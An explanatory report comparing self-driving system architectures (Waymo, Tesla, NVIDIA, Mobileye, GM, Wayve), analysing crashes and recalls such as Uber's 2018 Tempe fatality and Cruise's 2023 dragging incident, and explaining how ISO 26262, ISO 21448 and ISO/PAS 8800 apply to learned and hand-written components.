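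Now suppose the classical stack mistakes a plastic bag for a solid obstacle and the network correctly ignores it. The confidence switch gives the better result this time, because the boundary makes the car brake unnecessarily. NVIDIA has not published which of these rules the car applies or how the designers chose its thresholds, and a reviewer would need to know both to assess the design.

RoboHorizon reports that the whole system runs on a single NVIDIA chip, without LiDAR or detailed maps. The two stacks may therefore share cameras and a processor, even if their software is very different.

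NVIDIA is more open about the network itself. Its Alpamayo model, which runs on the end-to-end stack, is a vision-language-action model, meaning it takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. In a speech covered by Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Huang described it as trained "from camera-in to actuation-out". Anyone can download the parameters of Alpamayo 1 and the code to run it. But KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released neither the 80,000 hours of driving it used for training nor the training recipe. Outsiders can therefore test what the model does, but they can't inspect the data filters and rewards that show what NVIDIA wanted it to do. They also can't learn from the release how the production car's evaluator treats the model's output.

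### Mobileye

Mobileye and General Motors both call their designs "compound AI", meaning a combination of several specialised models and ordinary algorithms, but they differ considerably on which parts to keep separate.

Mobileye divides driving into sensing, planning and acting. It uses networks for sensing and planning, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz list time-to-contact as one of two kinds of calculation that stay analytic, meaning that the car works them out from formulas. If the image of a car ahead grows 2% wider in 0.1 seconds, the two cars will meet in about 5 seconds at their present speeds. The formula divides 0.1 seconds by 0.02 and does not need the distance or the true size of the car ahead. A network may still have to find that car in the image.

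The other is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how a careful driver should behave. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as core safety principles that a system does not need to learn. The published rule for following another car gives a minimum gap:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

The car behind travels at *v* and the car in front at *u*. The rule assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *c*. The car behind takes a time *ρ* to respond, might accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. With both cars at 50 km/h, *ρ* at 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *c* at 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 23 metres. Raising *b* to 6 m/s² reduces it to about 14 metres. (These values are illustrative, and Mobileye may use others.) Engineers and regulators can argue about whether a car can count on braking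 at 6 m/s² in the rain, and anyone can calculate how the answer changes the minimum gap.

Mobileye also keeps its sensing systems separate. If a camera, a radar and a LiDAR system disagree about whether to brake hard, the car can follow the majority. If each system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in about 3 cases in a million.

Mobileye can't use a simple majority vote for lane position, because three systems may each propose a different position. Instead, a "primary" system proposes the lane, a "guardian" checks whether the proposal is valid, and a "fallback" supplies another lane if the guardian rejects it. The car follows a wrong lane only if at least two of the three make a mistake, so the same calculation applies. Fog or a shared training error could still affect several systems at once.

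Mobileye publicly opposes end-to-end driving but includes some of it in its own design. According to the slides (undated, but they discuss Tesla's version 12.5), one of its networks has an extra output that produces control commands directly. Mobileye considers this output too unreliable to drive the car alone but acceptable as one redundant component.

### General Motors

*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes GM's system, in which sensor encoders are trained end-to-end and combine data from different sensors early in processing. Other networks turn the encoders' output into tracked objects and a map, both readable by people. The trajectory generator is also learned, and it receives these readable outputs along with the encoders' vectors. The analytic parts guide the trajectory generator and apply "guardrails" for physics, drivable space and safety margins directly to the trajectories.

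A guardrail for drivable space could be a simple geometric check. If a car is 1.9 metres wide and its centre line would pass 0.8 metres from the kerb on a planned trajectory, the car would overlap the kerb by 15 cm, and the guardrail should reject the trajectory. The kerb's position would still come from a learned perception output or a map. Agarwal does not give GM's formulas or explain what the car does after a rejection.

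GM and Mobileye use the same name for opposite approaches to combining sensors. GM merges the sensor data early in a shared network, which is roughly what Mobileye argues against. GM also plans to distil all its products from one general system, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars. If it succeeds, even adaptive cruise control could rely on a learned trajectory. However, Agarwal presents this as a strategy and names no models that already work this way.

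### Wayve

Wayve, a British company, set out in 2017 to train one network for the whole driving task, when most of the industry was still writing separate parts by hand. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in one of Wayve's diagrams, but no explanation of what it does. In 2024, Wayve wrote about training an "Emergency Reflex" that could use additional sensors. The reflex might be a learned part of the main network, a separate checker or something in between. Wayve's design may therefore be less of a single network than its marketing suggests.

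### The dispute over a single network

Almost all of these companies now use a network to generate the trajectory. They disagree about whether the driving system should also have separate parts that pass readable information to each other.

Tesla's main argument is that information is lost when separate parts pass results to each other. If perception passes on only "pedestrian, 28 metres, standing still", the planner can't take into account that she is looking at her phone or that the detection was uncertain. Elluswamy thinks engineers could in principle attach probabilities to every item, but that this works poorly in practice. He also argues that human preferences are difficult to write as code, and that a single network takes a predictable time to run, whereas branching code may not.

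This is a strong case against the old design, which used a list of objects and a hand-written planner. It is weaker against Waymo and GM, whose planners are also learned and receive vectors that could contain the detail missing from the list. Tesla's other evidence is that its software drove in China before being trained on any Chinese data. That would be impressive generalisation, but Tesla selected the videos shown in the talk, and Understanding AI reports no sign that Waymo's structure prevents it from expanding to new cities.

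Wayve and Tesla also appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple AI methods often beat more complex ones once they have enough data and computing power. Applying it to driving is a reasonable bet, but progress in language models is not evidence of how rare a driving network's worst mistakes will be.

Waymo's case against purely end-to-end systems is mostly about proving safety. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, says such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He argues that even the best models sometimes produce false outputs, and a car can't start over when that happens. Waymo has tried such systems and has more driverless experience than its rivals, so its opinion deserves some weight. However, Thirumalai gave no test results for comparing the designs. Axios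 points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with its head start.

GM's argument goes further than Waymo's public one. Agarwal considers an end-to-end network with guardrails but no readable perception output, and concludes that this design is safer than the network alone but still hard to inspect and validate. He also claims that structure reduces the amount of data a system needs. This would matter more to GM than to Tesla, which can collect video from a very large fleet.

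Mobileye has a mathematical argument against feeding several sensors into one network. Suppose the LiDAR is easy to interpret and wrong once in 1,000 cases, while the camera is equally reliable but much harder to learn from. A network trained on both soon learns to rely on the LiDAR, and is then right 99.9% of the time. Only the remaining 1 in 1,000 examples are useful for learning to interpret the camera, so learning to do so takes about 1,000 times as long as it would with the camera alone. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz prove a version of this for a simple artificial problem with five inputs, each +1 or −1. Training each sensor's system separately and taking a majority vote avoids the problem.

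It is unclear how much this matters for real cars. Engineers can train the camera network separately before joining it to the others, and GM's design includes such pre-training. The argument barely applies to Tesla, which relies on cameras and has no LiDAR for the network to depend on. It applies more directly to Waymo, whose encoder combines data from three kinds of sensor, although Mobileye's slides list Waymo as a compound system like Mobileye's own.

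Waymo and Tesla also disagree about which sensors to use. According to Thirumalai, Waymo found in training that visibility was far better with cameras, LiDAR and radar together than with any of them removed. Tesla uses cameras alone, mainly to save money. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per car as a comparable Tesla's. The two companies' approaches to maps are becoming more similar. Musk used to call self-driving that depends on maps brittle, but *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla is building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking. Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input, similar to a memory of the road.

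Understanding AI suggests that both sides exaggerate their differences. This seems right about training, but the systems still differ on the road in a way that matters significantly for safety assurance. A readable list of objects can prevent a crash only if something in the car checks the planned trajectory against it and can intervene. Waymo, NVIDIA, Mobileye and GM all describe a component that does this, but Tesla has not described one.

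| System | Perception | Planner | Controller | Runtime checker | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver assistance | Radar processing, often with a learned camera detector | Written rules | Classical feedback loop | Varies, rarely published | Textbook design and a supplier's description |
| Waymo | Learned, combining cameras, LiDAR and radar | Learned | Not disclosed | Separate "AI-based" layer that applies physical limits and traffic laws | Company posts and interviews |
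| Tesla | Learned, inside the driving network | Same network, which outputs steering and acceleration | Not disclosed | None described, apart from a cross-check between two chips | Release note and company talks |
| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | Learned in one stack, "classical" in the other | Learned, with a classical alternative | Not disclosed | Evaluator or boundary, depending on the account | Company pages and press reports |
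| Mobileye | Learned, with separate systems for different sensors | Learned, with analytic calculations | Not disclosed | RSS formulas, and a guardian for some outputs | Company slides and post |
| General Motors | Learned, with early sensor fusion and readable outputs | Learned, with analytic guidance | Not disclosed | Analytic guardrails on trajectories | Company engineering post |
| Wayve | Learned, inside the driving network | Same network | Not disclosed | "Safety expert" part with no published explanation | Outside analysis of company material |

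## When these systems fail, which part is at fault?

In the crashes investigators have described in most detail, more than one part was at fault. Perception or prediction gave a wrong or unstable output, and rules written by engineers made the result worse. Companies give much less detail in their recall filings, and in several they leave the cause blank.

There are four places to look for the fault:

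- a learned component, if a network's output was wrong;
- a classical component, if written code responded badly to adequate information;
- the interface, if two parts each worked roughly as intended but lost or misread what passed between them;
- a missing requirement, if nobody had specified what the car should do.

One way to classify a failure is to ask which single change would have prevented the harm. Often any one of several changes would have, so the same crash can belong to more than one category.

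### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause in its *Highway Accident Report*. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The investigators also had data from the driving system, which show what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

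| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
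| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the object's label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It then treated her as stationary or assumed she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Crossing one lane at a normal walking pace takes about three seconds, so a few seconds of positions under any label would have shown that she was moving across the road.

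The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and a rule for emergencies took effect. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because engineers were worried about false alarms, the software then delayed braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the safety driver to take control. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before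 the car hit her at 63 km/h.

Removing the one-second delay, the best-known detail of this crash, would probably not have saved her on its own. The speeds in the NTSB's timeline put the car about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 8.4 m/s², which was above Uber's limit but within the roughly 9 m/s² that police found the car could manage on that road. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h if the car had reached that deceleration at once. Because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h.

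Keeping her earlier positions would have helped much more. At 2.6 seconds the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit, so a correct prediction at that point would have avoided the emergency.

This crash therefore belongs under all four headings. The unstable labels came from perception, which probably relied on neural networks, although the NTSB does not describe the classifier in enough detail to be sure. Discarding the positions was a fault at the interface between perception and prediction. The delay came from hand-written code, and the system lacked a requirement to handle jaywalking.

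The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. That left emergency braking to a human who was only supposed to watch. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to prioritise if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic.

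After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can't prevent the collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made many other changes at the same time, so that estimate doesn't show how much each one contributed.

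### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, including a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise blacked out parts of the review, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

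The woman entered the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. A learned predictor estimated that she would be out of the taxi's lane before it arrived, so the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was in front of it. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the next lane because of oncoming traffic, and a Nissan was heading straight for her. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, so it did not respond to the danger. This looks like a missing requirement, since the software already had the information it needed.

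After the Nissan hit her, the taxi's software detected her only intermittently. She entered its lane 6.6 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Stopping in that distance from 30 km/h takes a deceleration of about 5 m/s², plus extra to compensate for brake delay. Exponent concluded that the taxi could have avoided her by braking immediately. It sent the braking command about half a second later, after detecting "occupied space" that it could not reliably label. Uber's software, by contrast, treated unlabelled objects as stationary and often ignored them.

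The taxi's next action did the most to worsen her injuries. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, a "Collision Detection Subsystem" chose between staying put and pulling over, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It mistook the frontal impact for a side impact. Exponent's review also found errors in locating the woman and the taxi itself (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb but failed to register this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again and reached 12 km/h. One wheel spun because her body was holding the car back, and the software treated this as a problem with the car's motion and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

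Pulling over after a minor side collision is a reasonable rule. It caused harm here because the taxi misjudged the collision, and the published material does not show whether a network made that mistake. But a rule requiring the taxi to wait for remote staff after hitting anything that might be a person would also have prevented the dragging, even if the taxi had made the same mistake. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened.

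Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction, so under ISO 21448 these failures were functional insufficiencies. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a crash. That is at least a partial defence of the first impact, but not of moving the car afterwards. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars in a filing that NHTSA dates to 7 November 2023.

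### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has filed more recalls than any other driverless taxi company, partly because it has far more cars on the road. It had filed six by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and it filed two more that November.

| Recall | Cars | What happened | What Waymo's account points to |
|---|---|---|---|
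| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Low "damage score" for the pole, and a road edge missing from the map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates and chains | No part named |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses | New prediction method combined with an older feature |
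| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car entered a flooded road | Wrong response to water it had detected |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the zone |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No part named |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car crashed after following an officer's directions | Response when something blocked the view of the officer |

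The towed pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck were oriented differently. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it a few minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, since every car in the fleet had the same software. It is also the clearest case of a fault in prediction, which is learned in Waymo's system.

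The utility pole stood in an alley with no kerb between it and the roadway. The software had given it a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, and the map did not mark the edge of the road. Waymo changed both the score and the map. The score could have come from a neural network or from a table that engineers filled in, and Waymo did not say which.

Collisions with gates and chains are harder to attribute to one part of the system. The recall covered software from before a release on 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A car could hit a chain for any of three reasons, each of which would need a different remedy: the LiDAR returned too few points, a network classified them as noise, or the planner treated the chain as safe to drive through.

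The most useful explanation is in the school-bus filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while children might still be crossing. The report lists 12 citations between September and November 2025, and no collisions.

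The fault was therefore in the interface between a new part and an old one. Someone testing the new predictor alone might have found it more accurate on average and approved it. The two goals were also ranked wrongly, because staying put for a school bus should have outranked getting out of its way, whatever the predictor's output. Waymo's remedy addressed this ranking. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had failed, because most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo may have found one cause and missed others.

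Perception apparently worked on the flooded road, which had a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that restricted driving at times and places where such floods were likely. The fault was either in the car's decision or in a missing requirement to stop, but the filing does not specify which.

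The construction zones show how a fix can fail when the cause is uncertain. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these events, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault. Waymo changed recognition, priorities and speed together, enabled its remote staff to help more, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

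The problem came back that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that eight cars drove in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The company reported no collisions or injuries, but by the end of November it still had no final fix. Keeping cars off freeways works whichever part is at fault, which may be why companies turn to such restrictions when they can't yet explain a failure.

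The second recall of November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's signals until something blocked its view. The software may have dropped the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view, although Waymo does not say this in its public statement. Claims Journal reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

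Waymo left the cause field on NHTSA's form blank in its school-bus, flood and June construction filings, and put what explanation it gave in the defect description. In the 2024 recalls, Waymo identified a wrong prediction and a wrong score, while in the 2026 recalls it mostly described what the cars did. This may reflect legal caution, or it may be harder to assign blame within a system that Waymo trains end-to-end.

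### Tesla

Tesla deliberately wrote the rule behind the rolling-stop recall, but other cases involve unintended faults. The most informative is a recall of 11,704 cars in October 2021, after some cars braked suddenly for no reason following a software update. Tesla told NHTSA that communication between the car's two driving chips could break down when the car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran less consistently than they should have, which produced false readings that vehicles ahead were moving towards the car, and the emergency braking system responded to those readings.

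Ordinary software had disrupted the timing of the networks' inputs, while the networks' parameters were fine. Anyone who looked only at the networks' output would have blamed the networks, but retraining them would not have fixed the fault. Tesla corrected it with another software update.

In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was in a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. It was following another car when Autopilot steered it out of its lane into the paved triangle before a motorway exit. With no car ahead, the cruise control sped up from about 100 to 114 km/h towards the speed the driver had set, and the car hit a barrier. The NTSB blamed the steering error on limitations in the vision software, and also blamed the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Cruise control should speed up on an empty road, but here that made the crash worse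 because the vision software had mistaken the triangle for a lane.

NHTSA's largest Autopilot investigation, which ended in April 2024, was mainly about supervision and found that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much it let them do. The fault was a missing or inadequate requirement for driver monitoring, which a better detector alone would not have fixed. In October 2024 the agency opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It suspected that the software had failed to detect that visibility was too poor for its cameras, or had failed to respond. Opening an investigation does not establish a cause.

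### Bugs in open-source stacks

Crashes are rare, so researchers have also studied the faults that developers fix in public code. The standard work is *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), by Garcia, Feng and colleagues. They searched 16,851 commits (recorded code changes) in Apollo and Autoware and analysed 499 bugs, according to the summary in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022). Garcia's team read the fixes and discussions, then classified each bug by its cause, its symptoms and the part it affected.

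The two most common causes of bugs were incorrectly implemented algorithms and incorrect configuration, such as a bad parameter value or build setting. Each accounted for a little over a quarter of the bugs. Planning had more bugs than any other part, also a little over a quarter. In stacks of this design, planning is mostly hand-written code. Lou and colleagues interviewed developers at ten companies, and several said the same of their own systems.

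Counts of bug fixes do not show that classical parts are more dangerous than learned ones. They undercount the failures of learned parts, because developers usually correct a network by retraining it, which appears in the public record as a new parameter file or not at all. They also give the same weight to a configuration error that stops the software from starting, which is harmless in a parked car, as to a planning error that sends the car into a wall.

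*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 fixes in the same two projects. Path planning, the flow of data between parts, and configuration again featured prominently. The larger sample makes the earlier result more credible for Apollo and Autoware, but the two studies are not fully independent because Garcia worked on both. Neither project resembles a stack in which one network chooses the trajectory. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that studies of this kind reveal potential problems without running the software. Such studies therefore can't show how often a bug would affect a car on the road.

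### Disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a self-driving car hands control back to its safety driver, or the driver takes over. California's 2014 testing rules required companies to report their disengagements each year, with a short description of each cause and the distance driven. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles (1.8 million km), sorted them by keywords in the descriptions, and attributed 64% to the machine-learning system.

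The bug studies seem to contradict this because they measure something different. Drivers take over because of what the car is doing, often because it has misread the scene, while developers fix a bug because they have found a fault in the code. The 64% also includes problems with decisions and control as well as perception, and some of the companies were probably still using hand-written planners. Companies write the descriptions themselves, often in a single line such as "incorrect behaviour prediction", so researchers can't check whether the original fault was in the predictor or in the tracker before it.

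The reports are even less useful for comparing companies. Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban roads and has a disengagement every 50,000 km, while another tests in a busy city centre and has one every 5,000 km. The second car may well be better. A company can also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the tests more dangerous. A falling rate within one company is some evidence of progress if the routes and the instructions to drivers stay the same.

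Uber's records before the Tempe crash show how hard it may be to find a rare failure from such data. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. According to the NTSB, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. In only two did the test car strike something, and in one of those the safety driver had already taken over. During the fatal trip, the system reported no sensor or system failure. To find out that the software discarded tracking history, someone would have had to read the code or stage a test with a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

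### How far the pattern goes

The public cases suggest a recurring weakness in which the software has relevant information and then stops using it. Uber's software discarded a woman's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a woman it had been following for more than 30 seconds, and Waymo's may have dropped an officer's instruction when the officer went out of sight. A test that scores a detector on separate images would miss this weakness because it doesn't check what the software keeps from one moment to the next.

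These cases are a poor basis for estimating the percentage of failures in each category. Even if Waymo's eight recalls were a random sample of its failures and four of them involved an interface, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 16% to 84%. The recalls are far from a random sample, because a company files one when it or the regulator recognises a repeated or serious defect. A single missed detection that leads to a hard stop rarely results in a public document. After a crash involving driver assistance, police and insurers may blame the driver and never examine the software. Failures that a second sensor or a runtime checker corrects also stay in the company's logs, so the public record gives little indication of how often learned parts make mistakes that other parts catch.

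Sorting failures into the four categories also requires visible boundaries between the parts. NTSB investigators could identify the fault in Uber's software because it recorded a label and a predicted path several times a second. If a single network had gone from sensor data to a trajectory, they would have had the sensor recordings and the car's movements, but only learned vectors in place of the labels and predicted paths.

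Investigators would then have to experiment. They could replay the recording with the bicycle removed, or with the woman on a marked crosswalk, and see whether the network braked. If it braked only without the bicycle, they would have found a condition that contributed to the crash. They still would not know whether the network had failed to recognise her, failed to retain her earlier movement, or learned from its training data that people with bicycles usually wait. Each explanation calls for different new data. The experiment also requires access to the company's network and a realistic way to edit the recordings.

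Checking whether a fix worked is easier because it does not require finding the faulty part. In the school-bus investigation, NHTSA can compare how often Waymo's cars passed stopped buses before and after the update, if it also knows how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

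## Which safety standards and laws apply to which part?

Car safety standards mostly apply according to how a part can fail, whether or not the part is learned. ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, ISO 21448 covers parts that work as built but perform inadequately, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to machine learning. Laws mostly cover the whole car and its manufacturer's processes, so the same rules usually apply to neural networks and hand-written code, though they are often harder to meet with neural networks.

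The standards are voluntary, but carmakers write them into supplier contracts, and regulators refer to them when judging a company's safety work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, draft guidance on the UN's driverless rules cites China's versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

### Unintended full braking

Suppose an emergency-braking system brakes as hard as it can for no reason at 120 km/h, with another car one second behind. ISO 26262 begins with this hazard, before engineers ask which part might cause it. They rate it on three scales:

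- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means that the dangerous situation occurs in more than 10% of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm.

If both cars brake at 9 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the front car is 13.5 m/s (49 km/h) slower by the time the rear car starts braking. That difference stays the same while both brake, so the rear car closes the 33-metre gap and hits the front car at that relative speed about 3.2 seconds after the front car starts braking. The collision could kill someone, particularly if the vehicle behind is a motorcycle, so the severity is S3. Traffic this close is common on busy motorways (E4), and few drivers could avoid the collision (C3).

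A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL. The result matches their sum: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). Unintended full braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets ASIL D. The grade depends partly on judgement, because a team that thinks cars follow this closely only 5% of the time would choose E3 and arrive at ASIL C.

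Engineers can also lower the grade by limiting what the system can do. If it can never brake harder than 4 m/s², the same driver behind loses only about 8 metres of the gap and does not collide. Controllability might then improve to C1, which gives ASIL B. But the limit also applies when someone really is in the road, and the car would then need 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 11.

The ASIL then applies to every part that could cause the unintended braking, unless engineers split the requirement. For ASIL D software, ISO 26262 "highly recommends" certain methods, and a company that leaves one out has to justify its choice. One is a demanding form of code coverage, in which tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose code triggers full braking only if the system has confirmed an object, a collision is less than a second away, and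 the driver is not steering around it. Four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a different condition false.

Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and colleagues inspect the code. At ASIL D, the person who makes the final safety assessment must be independent of the department that developed the system.

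For hardware, the ASIL D target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random failures per hour that would cause the hazard, such as a memory cell losing its contents. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, that allows fewer than four such failures a year across the fleet. The target does not apply to software, because a programming mistake is present in every copy of the program and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. An ASIL D rating therefore does not mean that a car brakes without reason less than once in 100 million hours.

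### Where a network does not fit

The software methods rely on engineers being able to write down what each unit of code should do. They can do this for Autoware's run-out module, but for a pedestrian detector they would have to define a pedestrian, so in practice much of the specification is a set of labelled images. An image that nobody thought to include is then a missing requirement, and no document shows that it is missing.

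Code coverage is also much less useful for a neural network. A network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph of an empty car park can execute almost all of a pedestrian detector's code without providing any evidence that the detector can find a pedestrian. That one test would give the detector higher code coverage than Baidu's automatic tests give Apollo.

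Inspection has a similar weakness, because a reviewer can check the code that multiplies the numbers but learns little from reading the numbers. Boundary tests work well for openpilot's torque limit, but engineers have no comparable list of images that fall just inside or just outside the category "pedestrian".

Much of ISO 26262 still applies to the hardware and software around a neural network. Engineers can protect the memory that holds the network's parameters, check that the car has loaded the right file and make sure each calculation finishes on time. Tesla's October 2021 recall involved a malfunction in this surrounding hardware and software, a communication fault between two chips that led to false braking.

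ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), includes an annex on the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning. In ISO's draft, this annex covered the parts of ISO 26262 on system and software development. Another annex covers what counts as a "software unit" in a system built on neural networks. ISO 26262 requires tests of each unit, so a company has to decide whether the unit is one layer of the network, the whole network, or the network together with the code that filters its output.

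### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a strict requirement between two parts, a step called ASIL decomposition. They can split an ASIL D requirement into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. The two must also be sufficiently independent, meaning that no single cause makes both fail and a failure in one does not spread to the other. The original hardware target still applies to the two parts together.

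If a camera network can trigger full braking only when a short radar program confirms that something is ahead, unintended braking requires both to be wrong. The engineers could then assign ASIL D to the radar program and develop the network under ordinary quality management. This is attractive because they already know how to develop a short, readable program to ASIL D, while the usual software methods do not work for a large network.

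However, the same design makes the car more likely to fail to brake for a pedestrian, because either part can now prevent braking. Neither part can make the car brake by itself, so engineers can't use this pair to split the requirement to brake for pedestrians. They could let either part trigger the brakes instead, but then either could also cause unintended braking.

Driver-assistance systems partly avoid this problem because a human is still driving. If automatic emergency braking fails to respond, the driver can press the pedal, so engineers may give the failure a low ASIL or none. A driverless car has nobody to press the pedal, so the controllability rating becomes C3, and failing to detect the pedestrian may be rated ASIL D. Driverless operation therefore puts much stricter requirements on detection, the part of the stack that depends most on neural networks.

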